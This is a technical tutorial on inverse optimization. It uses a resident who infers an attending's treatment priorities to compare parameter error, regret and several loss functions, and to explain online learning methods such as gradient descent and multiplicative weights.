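Parameter error is sometimes informative. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues simulated an agent who made six yes-or-no decisions under four randomly drawn constraints, and they compared seven ways of choosing an estimate from up to 100 observations. The estimates tended to approach the true objective as the data grew, and the three methods that came closest to it also made the best decisions, judged by that objective. Random constraints produce menus that differ in many directions, and this variation is needed to narrow the set of objectives consistent with the observed choices.

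Even then, the estimate may still be converging long after the recommendations have become optimal. In a noiseless version of the activities simulation, the suboptimality loss had a regret of 0.00 after 50 observations, when its parameter error was still 0.93. With 1,000 observations the error fell to 0.04, but the recommendations could not improve any further.

*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) calls an estimate *risk consistent* if its expected prediction error approaches the lowest that the model allows, and *estimation consistent* if the estimate itself approaches the true parameter. Estimation consistency needs stronger assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that the parameter converges when the predicted decisions do, provided that no other candidate parameter leads to the same decisions. Chan and colleagues give a strictly convex objective as an example of the assumptions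 required. Neither condition holds in the basic version of the resident's problem, because the objective is linear and, on a fixed set of finite menus, its weights can usually change slightly without changing the choices.

### The units of the attributes

If the ward scores mildness out of 10 instead of out of 1, every mildness score becomes ten times as large. The attending's weight on each point must then be a tenth of what it was, so c* changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.08), but the value of each treatment stays the same. The mildness weight in any estimate also shrinks to a tenth, so the estimate's distance from c* can change.

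Take the resident's estimate, (0.8, 0.6), and a colleague's estimate, (0.38, 0.92), both on the old scale:

| Estimate | Distance and angle from c*, mildness out of 1 | Distance and angle from c*, mildness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.28 and 16.3° | 0.20 and 3.3° |
| Colleague | 0.25 and 14.4° | 0.22 and 6.0° |

The colleague's estimate is closer to the true objective on the old scale, but the resident's is closer on the new one, by either distance or angle. Neither has changed any recommendations, and every recommendation has the same regret as before.

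Parameter error also treats decisive and irrelevant attributes equally. The attending prefers drug B to drug A by 0.08. The drugs differ by 0.4 in mildness, so an estimate that puts the weight on mildness at 0.3 instead of 0.8 shifts the comparison by 0.2 and reverses it. The same mistake in the weight on an attribute where the drugs differ by only 0.01 shifts the comparison by 0.005, which is too little to reverse it. Both mistakes add 0.5 to the 1-norm distance.

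One could repair the measure by weighting errors according to how much the attributes vary within menus. The weighted measure captures the error in the estimated differences in value between options, so units no longer matter and shared attributes drop out. But it still penalises errors that don't change which option is recommended. For example, an estimate under which drug B beats drug A by 0.2 gets the size of the difference wrong but still leads to the right recommendation.

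### Regret has a scale as well

Halving every weight in c* halves the regret of every recommendation without changing any choice. Any learner would have low regret if the agent's weights were tiny, so regret may seem as arbitrary as parameter error.

The usual reply is to fix the length of c*. Besbes and colleagues set it to one and note that their regret bound is proportional to the length, so the bound can be read as a loss per unit length of the agent's objective. They also point out that another algorithm might have low regret on a short c* merely because it is short. Their own algorithm uses only directions, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the agent having small weights.

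Under this convention, regret still depends partly on the attributes' units. When the ward starts scoring mildness out of 10, the length of c* falls from 1 to about 0.61, and a regret of 0.08 becomes 0.13 per unit of length. This adjustment multiplies the regret of every learner watching the same attending by the same factor, so it can't alter their ranking, as a change in parameter error can. But if one resident has a regret of 0.08 with one attending and another has 0.04 with a different attending, we can't tell who learned better unless we assume that the two attendings care equally strongly.

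Another option is to divide the loss by the value the agent obtained, as Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues do in their simulations. Drug B was worth 0.70, so the loss of 0.08 is about 11%. This percentage doesn't depend on the length of c* or the units of the attributes, but it does depend on benefits that all the options share. If every treatment were worth 1 more, the same loss would be less than 5%. Percentages are therefore most useful for comparing learners on the same menus.

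### When the weights are what one wants

Some people who study choices have little interest in making recommendations. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues mention transport planners who want to know how passengers choose routes, and researchers who track a biological system to infer the unknown criterion they think it optimises. Those researchers want to find the criterion itself, so incorrect weights that reproduce the observed behaviour would be a failure, even with zero regret.

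Others want the weights so that they can change the menu. Bärmann and colleagues suggest that a store could use its customers' utilities to decide which goods to stock. The store would need to know how much its customers value a product when a competing product is removed, and past purchases may provide little information about that. The angle between ĉ and c* matters here because it limits the regret that an unfamiliar menu can cause.

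The gap can be large even in the resident's problem. Suppose the hospital asks how many points of effectiveness the attending would give up for one point of mildness. The answer is the ratio of the weights, 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. If the menu with drug B were the only one that ever came up on the ward, a resident could have no further regret and still give any answer between 1 and 2, so an honest resident would report the range.

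Parameter error is a reasonable score for these purposes, at least in simulations, but adopting it doesn't make the weights easier to learn. Market researchers who use conjoint analysis also want the utility function, and they get closer to it by choosing the questions. An analyst limited to existing menus can instead look for two objectives that both explain the observed choices but give the most different answers to the question at hand. For the hospital's question, those would be the objectives with the lowest and highest ratios of weights. If the two answers are close enough for the hospital's decision, it doesn't need to know c* more precisely.

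## How do the losses used in inverse optimization differ?

Since the learner can't compute its regret, it has to improve its estimate by making some other number small, and papers on inverse optimization use several. For a single round with observed action x, recommendation x̂ and estimate ĉ, the main losses are:

- The *estimate loss*, c*·(x − x̂), which is the regret of the round.
- The *suboptimality loss*, ĉ·(x̂ − x), which is how far the agent's action falls short of the best action under the estimate.
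- The *total loss*, (ĉ − c*)·(x̂ − x), which is the estimate loss plus the suboptimality loss. It is also the quantity that linked regret to parameter error in the previous section.
- The *action-prediction loss*, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the squared distance between the two actions.
- The *count of mismatched actions*, which is 1 if x̂ differs from x and 0 otherwise.
- The *optimality-condition residual*, which is how badly x violates the conditions that a best action under ĉ must satisfy. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, so many papers call it the KKT residual.

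| Loss | Can the learner compute it? | Convex in ĉ? | Effect of ĉ = 0 or rescaling | What a zero means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate loss | No | No | Rescaling has no effect; at ĉ = 0 the loss depends on how the learner breaks ties | The recommendation was as good as the agent's action under c* |
| Suboptimality loss | Yes | Yes | Zero at ĉ = 0; proportional to the length of ĉ | The agent's action is best under ĉ, perhaps tied |
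| Total loss | No | No | Shrinking ĉ removes the suboptimality part but leaves the regret | Both actions are best under both objectives |
| Action-prediction loss | Yes | No | Rescaling has no effect; at ĉ = 0 the loss depends on how the learner breaks ties | The two actions have the same attributes |
| Count of mismatched actions | Yes | No | Rescaling has no effect; at ĉ = 0 the count depends on how the learner breaks ties | The learner recommended the agent's action |
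| Optimality-condition residual | Yes, if known convex constraints describe the menu | Yes | Zero at ĉ = 0; proportional to the length of ĉ | The agent's action is best under ĉ, perhaps tied |

If the agent always has a single best action and takes it, every loss in the table is zero at ĉ = c*. The losses differ in how they penalize wrong estimates and in which other estimates also give zero loss.

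Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that the suboptimality loss is the regret with the two objectives swapped. The estimate loss uses c* to value the action that is optimal under ĉ, while the suboptimality loss uses ĉ to value the action that is optimal under c*. The swap makes the loss computable, because the learner knows ĉ and has seen the agent's action.

### Names that differ between papers

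"Prediction loss" is the name most likely to mislead, because papers use it for different quantities. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2021), in *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*, define it as the squared distance between the observed and predicted actions, which the learner can compute. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, define it as the squared distance between the estimated and true weights, and rule it out because the learner gets no direct feedback on the weights. In a footnote, they attribute this second loss to an earlier version of Chen and Kılınç-Karzan's paper, among others. But that version (Chen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2020) also measured the distance between actions, so the attribution seems to be a slip.

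The action version is also called the predictability loss. The estimate loss is also called "decision regret", or the "SPO loss" in work on *smart predict, then optimize*. In that work, analysts learn to forecast costs and can look up the true costs of past decisions, so they can compute the estimate loss, which the resident can't. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan called the total loss the "aggregate loss" in the earlier version of their paper.

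### Two mistakes, scored by every loss

Take c* = (0.6, 0.8) and two menus:

- On the clear-cut menu {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, the agent takes (0, 1), worth 0.8. A learner with ĉ = (0.8, 0.6) recommends (1, 0), worth 0.6.
- On the near-tie menu {(1, 0), (0, 0.76)}, the agent takes (0, 0.76), worth 0.608. A learner with ĉ = (0.61, 0.79) recommends (1, 0), worth 0.6.

| Loss | Clear-cut menu, ĉ = (0.8, 0.6) | Clear-cut menu, ĉ = (8, 6) | Near-tie menu, ĉ = (0.61, 0.79) |
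|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate loss (regret) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Suboptimality loss | 0.2 | 2 | 0.0096 |
| Total loss | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.0176 |
| Action-prediction loss | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Mismatched actions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimality-condition residual | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.0076 |

The agent loses 25 times as much from the mistake on the clear-cut menu as from the one on the near-tie menu. The action-prediction loss is only about a quarter larger on the clear-cut menu, and the count of mismatched actions is the same for both.

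The middle column shows the effect of multiplying the estimate by ten. The learner still recommends (1, 0) and the regret is still 0.2, but the suboptimality loss rises from 0.2 to 2. Dividing the estimate by 100 instead would lower the loss to 0.002, again without changing the recommendation. A learner can therefore reduce this loss just by shrinking its weights, which is probably why minimising it produced weights close to zero in the simulation with ten dials.

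Fixing the length of ĉ prevents this, but the suboptimality loss can still differ greatly from the regret. On the clear-cut menu, the estimate (0.71, 0.704) has a suboptimality loss of 0.006 and a regret of 0.2, because the options almost tie under the estimate but not under the agent's objective. On the near-tie menu, the estimate (1, 0) has a suboptimality loss of 1 and a regret of 0.008, for the opposite reason. As *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* notes, an upper bound on one loss doesn't give an upper bound on the other. An upper bound on the total loss applies to both, since neither can be negative.

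### The optimality-condition residual

The residuals in the table can be computed only if each menu is described by constraints. For the clear-cut menu, the constraints are that neither attribute is negative and their sum is at most 1. These constraints add blends and the option (0, 0) to the menu, but none of these additions is better than the best of the original two options.

An action is best under ĉ if two conditions hold. First, ĉ must be a sum of non-negative multiples of the constraints' directions (*stationarity*). Second, only constraints that bind at the action may have a positive multiple (*complementary slackness*). At (0, 1), the binding constraints have directions (1, 1) and (−1, 0). No sum of non-negative multiples of these equals ĉ = (0.8, 0.6). The nearest is (0.7, 0.7), and its distance from ĉ, 0.14, is the residual. In general, the analyst chooses the multiples that minimize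 the total violation of the two conditions.

If the analyst requires stationarity and measures only the violation of complementary slackness, the residual on the clear-cut menu is 0.2, the same as the suboptimality loss. The two are equal by duality whenever the objective and the constraints are linear. The residual therefore adds little to the suboptimality loss in the resident's problem, and it can't be computed for a menu of separate options unless someone can describe blends of those options by constraints.

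Its main advantage is that it takes little computation to minimise. *Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning* (Dong, Chen and Zeng, 2018) suggests using it on old data to find a good starting estimate, then switching to the action-prediction loss.

### Why matching actions is usually the wrong target

Suppose the agent weighs both attributes equally and takes (0, 1) from the clear-cut menu. A learner that knows the weights exactly may still recommend (1, 0), because the two options tie. The action-prediction loss is then 2, even though the recommendation is as good as the agent's choice. Dong and colleagues find that such ties are common in problems with many variables and constraints, and call them a major challenge.

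One loss measures the distance from the observed action x to the *nearest* action that is optimal under the estimate. A perfect estimate then has zero loss however the agent breaks ties. But so does ĉ = 0, which makes every action optimal, so Dong and colleagues note that the estimate sometimes needs normalising. Even a normalised estimate can have zero loss and lead to a bad recommendation. If c* = (0.6, 0.8) and ĉ = (0.7, 0.7), the agent's action (0, 1) is among the optimal actions under ĉ, so the loss is zero, but the learner may recommend (1, 0) at a regret of 0.2.

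Near-ties cause a different problem, because there are real differences in value but they are tiny. Suppose the near-tie menu comes up ten times and the menu {(1, 0), (0, 0.5)} comes up once. From the latter, the agent takes (1, 0), worth 0.6 against 0.4. Compare two estimates:

| | ĉ = (0.61, 0.79) | ĉ = (0.4, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | All ten near-ties | The one other menu |
| Mismatched actions | 10 | 1 |
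| Action-prediction loss | 15.8 | 1.25 |
| Suboptimality loss | 0.096 | 0.05 |
| Total loss | 0.176 | 0.25 |
| Regret | 0.08 | 0.2 |

A learner that tries to match actions would prefer (0.4, 0.9), although the agent loses two and a half times as much with it. The suboptimality loss is also lower for this estimate. Neither estimate minimises any of these losses, since all of them are zero at c*, but a learner that hasn't yet found an estimate with zero loss may well have to choose between imperfect ones.

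Distance between actions tracks regret much better if near-ties never occur. Sakaue and colleagues define a *gap condition*, which requires some Δ > 0 such that c*·(x − x̂) ≥ Δ‖x − x̂‖ for every alternative x̂ on every menu. The agent then loses at least Δ for each unit of distance from its choice x, so a recommendation with small regret must be close to x. The inequality holds for Δ up to 0.14 on the clear-cut menu, but only up to 0.006 on the near-tie menu.

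Curvature has a similar effect. If the agent's objective has sufficiently strong diminishing returns, each further step away from the best action loses more value than the last. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan use a result that the suboptimality loss is at least γ/2 times the action-prediction loss, where γ measures the curvature of the estimated objective. A small suboptimality loss then guarantees that the predicted action is close to the observed one. A linear objective has no curvature, so γ is zero and the result gives no guarantee.

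Someone who wants to forecast behaviour may still have good reason to match actions. Dong and colleagues defend the squared distance because it has a direct physical meaning, and one of their examples is an online shop that wants to predict what a customer will buy. If the vector records quantities, the shop can read the error in units of goods. A traffic planner likewise wants to know which road drivers will take, even if drivers value two roads equally. But the planner cannot predict the choice in an exact tie from the weights alone, and would also need a model of how drivers break ties.

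The count of mismatched actions also gives an upper bound on the total regret. By convention, weights and actions have length at most one, so each mismatch adds at most 2 to the regret, and the total is at most twice the count. The resident can compute this bound without knowing c*, but it is very loose if most mismatches are near-ties.

### Why convexity matters

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Algorithms can minimise convex functions reliably, because any downhill path leads to the lowest value.

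Chen and Kılınç-Karzan give an example with a single weight. When it is written for an agent that maximises, c* = 1 and the menu is every number from −1 to 1. The agent chooses 1. The learner also chooses 1 if its estimate is positive, but chooses −1 if it is negative.

| Estimate ĉ | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate loss | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Action-prediction loss | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
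| Suboptimality loss | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total loss | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate loss isn't convex, because the line joining its values at −1 and 1 has a height of 1.5 at −0.5, where the loss is 2. The action-prediction loss isn't convex for the same reason. The total loss isn't convex either, because the line joining its values at −1 and 0.5 has a height of 2.67 at −0.5, where the loss is 3.

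The suboptimality loss falls steadily as a negative estimate rises towards zero, so the learner can tell which way to adjust the estimate. The estimate loss and the action-prediction loss are flat on either side of zero, so they don't provide this guidance. The suboptimality loss is also convex for every menu and any number of attributes, because it is the maximum of ĉ·(x′ − x) over all options x′, and each of these values is linear in ĉ.

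In a second example, Chen and Kılınç-Karzan show how a learner can get stuck where the loss is flat. The true weight is 0, the learner starts from an estimate of 3, and every estimate of 1 or more leads to the wrong prediction, with an action-prediction loss of 1. In round t, the learner chooses a new estimate to minimise 1/t times the loss plus half the squared distance from the old estimate. Moving below 1 would increase the distance term by at least 2 and reduce the loss term by at most 1, so the learner stays at 3 and is wrong in every round. Following the slope of a suitable linear loss instead takes the estimate from 3 to 2, 1.5, 1.17 and 0.92, after which the learner makes no more mistakes. The agent's objective in this example is highly artificial because it jumps at a single point, but flat stretches also occur with ordinary finite menus.

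Minimising the action-prediction loss over a batch of data is computationally hard in general. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues ran a simulation with noisy choices in which minimising it took 6,192 seconds, compared with 230 for the suboptimality loss. But the difference depends heavily on the problem, and in their noiseless simulation the action-prediction loss took 236 seconds.

### The suboptimality loss as a Fenchel–Young loss

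Sakaue and colleagues show that the suboptimality loss belongs to a family that was already familiar in machine learning, the *Fenchel–Young losses*. Each loss in the family comes from a function Ω, which one can think of as assigning a cost to every conceivable action. The loss of weights c, given an observed action x, is

L(c; x) = max over all x′ of [c·x′ − Ω(x′)] − [c·x − Ω(x)].

This is the most that anyone with weights c could obtain after costs, minus what the observed action obtains. If Ω(x) = ½‖x‖², the best x′ is c itself, and the formula reduces to ½‖c − x‖², the ordinary squared error. If Ω is instead zero on the menu and infinite everywhere else, only options on the menu can compete, and the formula becomes the suboptimality loss. (Li and colleagues' method, which did well in the earlier simulations, uses a different Ω.)

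General results about the family imply that the loss is never negative and is convex in c, and that x̂ − x is a *subgradient* at ĉ. A subgradient is the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph of the loss at ĉ and never rises above it. These properties don't require the menu to be convex or the agent's action to be optimal. Bärmann and colleagues had already proved them for an agent who chooses optimally.

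The slope also explains where the total loss comes from. On the clear-cut menu, the suboptimality loss of weights (c₁, c₂) is c₁ − c₂ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. At ĉ = (0.8, 0.6), the loss is 0.2 and its slope is (1, −1). A straight line with that slope falls from 0.2 at ĉ to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 at c* = (0.6, 0.8), and this drop of 0.4 is the total loss. The suboptimality loss itself falls only to zero, a drop of 0.2, which is the suboptimality loss at ĉ. The line therefore ends 0.2 below the suboptimality loss at c*, and this gap is the estimate loss.

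Online-learning researchers call the drop along the line the *linearised regret*. A learner's regret with respect to a loss is the learner's accumulated loss minus that of a fixed comparator. A convex loss lies above its tangent lines, so the linearised regret is at least as large as the regret with respect to the loss. Here the difference between the two is the value the agent would lose by following the recommendation, whereas normally it is only slack in a proof.

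### Chen and Kılınç-Karzan's simple loss

Chen and Kılınç-Karzan use a *simple loss*, (c − c*)·(x̂ − x), where c can vary but x̂ stays fixed at the action the learner recommended. At c = ĉ it equals the total loss. The total loss isn't convex because x̂ can jump when ĉ changes. Holding x̂ fixed removes the jumps and makes the simple loss linear in c. The learner can't compute the loss's value, which depends on c*, but it can compute the slope, x̂ − x. When the agent's choices are optimal, the regret with respect to the simple loss is at least as large as the accumulated total loss, so low regret keeps both the suboptimality loss and the estimate loss low.

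Sakaue and colleagues object to a linear loss on conceptual grounds. If the weights can't be negative and must sum to one, a linear function is usually minimised by giving one attribute all the weight. That would be a strange description of a doctor's priorities, and the weights that minimise the accumulated suboptimality loss are more plausible. The objection doesn't affect the bounds on regret, and algorithms that use only the slope at the current estimate make the same updates with either loss.

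Chen and Kılınç-Karzan compared the simple loss with Dong and colleagues' use of the action-prediction loss. They simulated customers who chose quantities of 50 goods over 500 rounds, with 50 random instances of each type of problem. When the customers' only constraint was a budget, the methods reduced average regret at similar rates, whichever loss was used to measure it. A run took about 0.08 seconds with the faster of the two simple-loss algorithms and 146 seconds with the action-prediction loss. When customers faced ten resource constraints instead, average regret still fell towards zero with the simple-loss algorithms but levelled off above zero with the action-prediction method.

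In these two tests, the customers' utility was strongly curved, so they always had a single best purchase and ties could not have misled the action-prediction method. The method probably failed because its loss was not convex. Dong and colleagues prove their regret bound under an extra condition that makes the loss convex. According to Chen and Kılınç-Karzan, they verify that condition only for the case where the customer can always afford what they would buy with no constraints. For yes-or-no purchases, Chen and Kılınç-Karzan had no practical way to run the action-prediction method.

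### Ruling out zero and indifference

The suboptimality loss is computable and convex, but it is zero at ĉ = 0 and at any other estimate that makes the agent's action tie for best. The usual convention of requiring ĉ to have length one excludes zero. However, the vectors of length one form the surface of a ball, which isn't convex, so the minimisation becomes harder. In one simulation, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues instead require the largest absolute weight to be 1. They solve a separate linear program for each choice of which weight is largest and whether it is positive or negative, which makes 20 programs for ten weights. Bärmann and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to one, which keeps the set convex but assumes the analyst knows the sign of every weight.

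Neither convention excludes ties. The estimate (0.7, 0.7) has a length of almost one and a suboptimality loss of zero on the clear-cut menu.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore propose choosing the *incenter* of the consistent set, the direction that is farthest in angle from the set's boundary. Ties occur on the boundary, so the incenter keeps as far from them as possible. It solves the problem

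maximise r, subject to ĉ·(x_t − x) ≥ r‖x_t − x‖ for every option x on every menu X_t, with ‖ĉ‖ = 1.

This resembles the gap condition, with ĉ in place of c*. The length constraint makes the problem non-convex. But if the consistent set has an interior, the analyst can set r to 1, drop the length constraint and find the shortest ĉ that satisfies the inequalities. This problem is convex and has the same solution, apart from its length.

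Take the two choices that limited the direction of c* to between 45° and 63.4°. The agent took (0, 1) over (1, 0), and (2, 0) over (0, 1). The inequalities are

c₂ − c₁ ≥ √2 and 2c₁ − c₂ ≥ √5,

and the shortest solution is (3.65, 5.06). Its direction is 54.2°, halfway between the limits and about 1° from c*. Being in the middle doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth, however. A further choice from the near-tie menu raises the lower limit to 52.8° and moves the incenter to 58.1°, which is 5° from c*.

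Besbes and colleagues use a different centre, the *circumcenter*, which minimises the largest angle to any consistent objective. The two centres coincide in two dimensions but can differ in higher ones. The circumcenter protects against the worst possible c*, while the incenter protects against small errors in the data. The circumcenter is computationally intractable in general. In Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' noiseless simulation with yes-or-no decisions, it took 1,323 seconds to compute, compared with 98 for the incenter. The incenter also led to better decisions on new problems.

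The incenter exists only if some objective explains all the data. For other cases, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues turn the same idea into a loss, the *augmented suboptimality loss*:

max over x′ in the menu of [ĉ·(x′ − x) + d(x, x′)],

where d is a distance between actions. Without d, this is the suboptimality loss. With it, the agent's action has to beat every alternative by a margin at least as large as the distance between them. These are the values on the clear-cut menu, where the two options are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart:

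| Estimate | Suboptimality loss | Augmented suboptimality loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| (8, 6) | 2 | 3.41 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1.21 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 |

Under the augmented loss, zero estimates and estimates that leave the learner indifferent between actions no longer score well. Shrinking a wrong estimate still lowers the loss, but never below 1.41. Lengthening a correct estimate brings the loss down to zero, at which point the agent's action is the only best action under ĉ, so the learner must recommend it and has no regret. The augmented loss is also convex, and it is never smaller than the distance between x and x̂. Regret can't exceed that distance when c* has length at most one, so the loss is an upper limit on regret that the learner can compute. This limit is rarely tight. For the estimate (0.8, 0.6), it is 1.61,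 while the regret is 0.2.

The method penalizes the length of ĉ because the weights could otherwise grow without limit. With ordinary length as the distance, it closely resembles a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. In a noiseless simulation with six continuous and six yes-or-no decisions, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues found that the augmented loss gave more accurate weights, closer actions and lower regret than four alternatives, including the plain suboptimality loss and the action-prediction loss.

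Near-ties are still a problem for the augmented loss. On the near-tie menu, the agent's action is better under c* by only 0.008, while the two options are 1.26 apart. The weights would have to be 157 times as long to bring the loss to zero, compared with 7 times on the clear-cut menu. A strong penalty on length prevents that, and the near-tie then pulls the estimate towards a larger margin on a comparison that hardly matters to the agent. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty's strength by testing the fitted weights on held-out data.

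## How can a learner reduce a loss it never observes?

A learner can reduce its regret without knowing c*, even though regret depends on c*, because it only needs to know which way to move its estimate, not the size of its loss. After each mistake, it gets this direction from the difference x̂_t − x_t between its recommendation and the agent's choice, both of which it observes. This difference is a subgradient (a slope) of the suboptimality loss at ĉ_t.

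A slope is all that the standard methods require. In online convex optimization, a learner picks a point each round and incurs a convex loss there. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, studies a version in which the learner sees one subgradient per round and need not see the value of the loss. Guarantees for such methods have the form

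sum over t of (ĉ_t − c)·(x̂_t − x_t) ≤ B for every allowed objective c,

where B depends on the number of rounds and on the sizes of the menus and of the set of allowed objectives. The learner's updates don't involve c, which appears only in the analysis. Because the inequality holds for every c at once, it holds for c*, even though nobody can say which c that is. Putting c = c* and splitting the sum gives

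sum of ĉ_t·(x̂_t − x_t) + sum of c*·(x_t − x̂_t) ≤ B.

The first sum is the accumulated suboptimality loss and the second is the regret. Neither can be negative, because x̂_t is best under ĉ_t and x_t is best under c*. So the regret is at most B.

The resident can also compute the accumulated suboptimality loss and subtract it from B. If B is 40 and that loss is 15, the regret is at most 25, though the resident still can't tell its exact value.

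### Online gradient descent

Bärmann and colleagues obtain such a guarantee from *online gradient descent*, a general method that Martin Zinkevich analysed in 2003. The learner first fixes a convex set of allowed objectives that contains c*, such as all vectors of length at most one, and starts from any estimate in it. In each round it recommends x̂_t, a best action under ĉ_t, sees the agent's action x_t, and updates the estimate in two steps:

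1. Compute ĉ_t − η(x̂_t − x_t), where η is a positive number, the *step size*.
2. Take the allowed objective nearest to the result as ĉ_{t+1}.

Step 1 lowers the weight on every attribute that the recommendation had more of than the agent's choice, and raises the weight on every attribute it had less of. If the two actions are the same, the estimate doesn't change. Step 2, the *projection*, changes the estimate only when step 1 moves it outside the allowed set.

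Take c* = (0.6, 0.8), ĉ_1 = (0.8, 0.6) and η = 0.15. On the menu {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, the learner recommends (1, 0) and the agent takes (0, 1). The difference is (1, −1), so the new estimate is

(0.8, 0.6) − 0.15·(1, −1) = (0.65, 0.75).

The new estimate has length 0.99, so the projection doesn't change it. Under this estimate, the two options have values 0.65 and 0.75, and the learner chooses correctly. The learner also chooses correctly on {(2, 0), (0, 1)}, where the values are 1.3 and 0.75. If only these two menus ever come up, the updates stop after a total regret of 0.2, and the estimate stays 0.07 away from c*.

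The step size affects how many mistakes come before that. These are the results if the two menus alternate:

| Step size | Rounds with a mistake | Total regret | Final estimate | Remaining distance from c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1, 3 and 5 | 0.6 | (0.68, 0.72) | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.2 | (0.65, 0.75) | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.8 | (0.51, 0.81) | 0.09 |

The learner needs three corrections to get past equal weights with a step of 0.04, but with a step of 0.4 it overshoots and gets the second menu wrong too. The best step depends on c*, so the learner can't pick it in advance.

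### Why fitting the past choices is not enough

A more obvious method, called *follow the leader*, is to choose in each round an objective that minimises the suboptimality loss on all the data so far. Bärmann and colleagues give a counterexample in which its average regret does not go to zero.

A sequence of menus that causes this trouble is easy to construct. Suppose the learner starts at (0.8, 0.6) and, after each mistake, moves to the nearest objective that fits every choice so far. The agent chooses (0, 1) from every menu.

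| Menu | Estimate before the round | Suboptimality loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(0.9, 0), (0, 1)} | (0.800, 0.600) | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| {(0.99, 0), (0, 1)} | (0.740, 0.666) | 0.067 | 0.206 |
| {(0.999, 0), (0, 1)} | (0.707, 0.700) | 0.006 | 0.2006 |
| {(0.9999, 0), (0, 1)} | (0.704, 0.703) | 0.0006 | 0.20006 |

The learner can observe the suboptimality loss, which falls towards zero, but the regret never drops below 0.2. Each correction is just large enough to fit the latest choice, so the next menu needs to differ only slightly for the learner to be wrong again.

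After the first of these menus, gradient descent with a step of 0.15 updates the estimate, and the projection shortens the result slightly to (0.663, 0.748). The new estimate gets all the other menus right. Gradient descent takes a full step because its move depends on the difference between the two actions, not on how large the mistake looks under the estimate.

Follow the leader may do well when nobody is choosing the menus to defeat it. In Bärmann and colleagues' simulation with 50 divisible goods, it was making practically optimal decisions by the end of 500 rounds, though large early errors slowed the fall of its average. The learner can get a guarantee by summing the slopes x̂_t − x_t instead of the losses and adding a penalty that keeps the estimate from changing too much between rounds. Sakaue and colleagues analyse this method, *follow the regularized leader*, and recover guarantees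 of the same order as those of Bärmann and colleagues.

### The √T bound

A full step can move the estimate further from c*. Suppose that after reaching (0.65, 0.75), the learner meets the menu {(1.2, 0), (0, 1)}. It recommends (1.2, 0), which is worth 0.72 to the agent, when (0, 1) is worth 0.8, so the regret is 0.08. The update moves the estimate to (0.46, 0.89), which is 0.16 from c*, more than twice as far as before.

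Expanding the square shows when an update helps. Before the projection,

(new distance)² = (old distance)² − 2η·(total loss) + η²·‖x̂_t − x_t‖²,

where both distances are from c*. In the first round of the run, this is 0.08 − 0.12 + 0.045 = 0.005. On the later menu, it is 0.005 − 0.033 + 0.055 = 0.027. A large total loss pulls the estimate towards c*, but the last term pushes it away by an amount that doesn't depend on the loss.

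The guarantee follows by adding up this equation over all rounds. The projection can't take the estimate further from c*, since c* is in the convex set. The intermediate distances cancel, and the final squared distance can't be negative, so

sum of total losses ≤ ‖ĉ_1 − c*‖²/(2η) + (η/2)·(sum of ‖x̂_t − x_t‖²).

If all objectives and actions have length at most one, as is conventional, the first term is at most 2/η and the second at most 2ηT. Choosing η = 1/√T makes these bounds equal, so the sum of the total losses is at most 4√T. The regret is therefore also at most 4√T, and the average regret per round is at most 4/√T. This average bound is 0.1 after 1,600 rounds and 0.01 after 160,000.

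A learner that doesn't know T can use steps that shrink like 1/√t. For this version, Bärmann and colleagues bound the average by 3LK/(2√T), where L is the largest distance between two allowed objectives and K is the largest distance between two actions on the same menu. Under the same convention, L and K are each at most 2, so the bound is at most 6/√T.

The number of attributes doesn't appear in these bounds. They hold however the menus arise, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing the learner's estimate. According to Bärmann and colleagues, the average error still vanishes when an attending's priorities drift, provided the total distance the hidden objective moves grows more slowly than √T.

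### Multiplicative weights

If all the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the learner can multiply instead of adding. The *multiplicative weights* algorithm comes from a problem in which a player repeatedly picks one of d options at random and then sees what each would have cost. It keeps a probability for each option and lowers the probabilities of the expensive ones. Bärmann and colleagues reinterpret the probabilities as the weights of an objective, so the learner draws nothing at random. The learner gives each attribute a score of 1 to begin with, and each round goes as follows:

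1. Divide the scores by their sum to get ĉ_t.
2. See the menu, recommend a best action x̂_t under ĉ_t, and see the agent's action x_t.
3. If the actions differ, divide x̂_t − x_t by its largest entry in absolute value and call the result y_t. Its entries lie between −1 and 1. If the actions are the same, set y_t to zero.
4. Multiply the score of each attribute by 1 − η times that attribute's entry in y_t.

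The estimate (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.571, 0.429) when rescaled to sum to one, and c* becomes (0.429, 0.571). After the mistake on {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, y_t is (1, −1). With η = 0.15, the learner multiplies the first score by 0.85 and the second by 1.15, then rescales to get the new estimate (0.496, 0.504). This change is barely enough for the learner to get both menus of the earlier run right.

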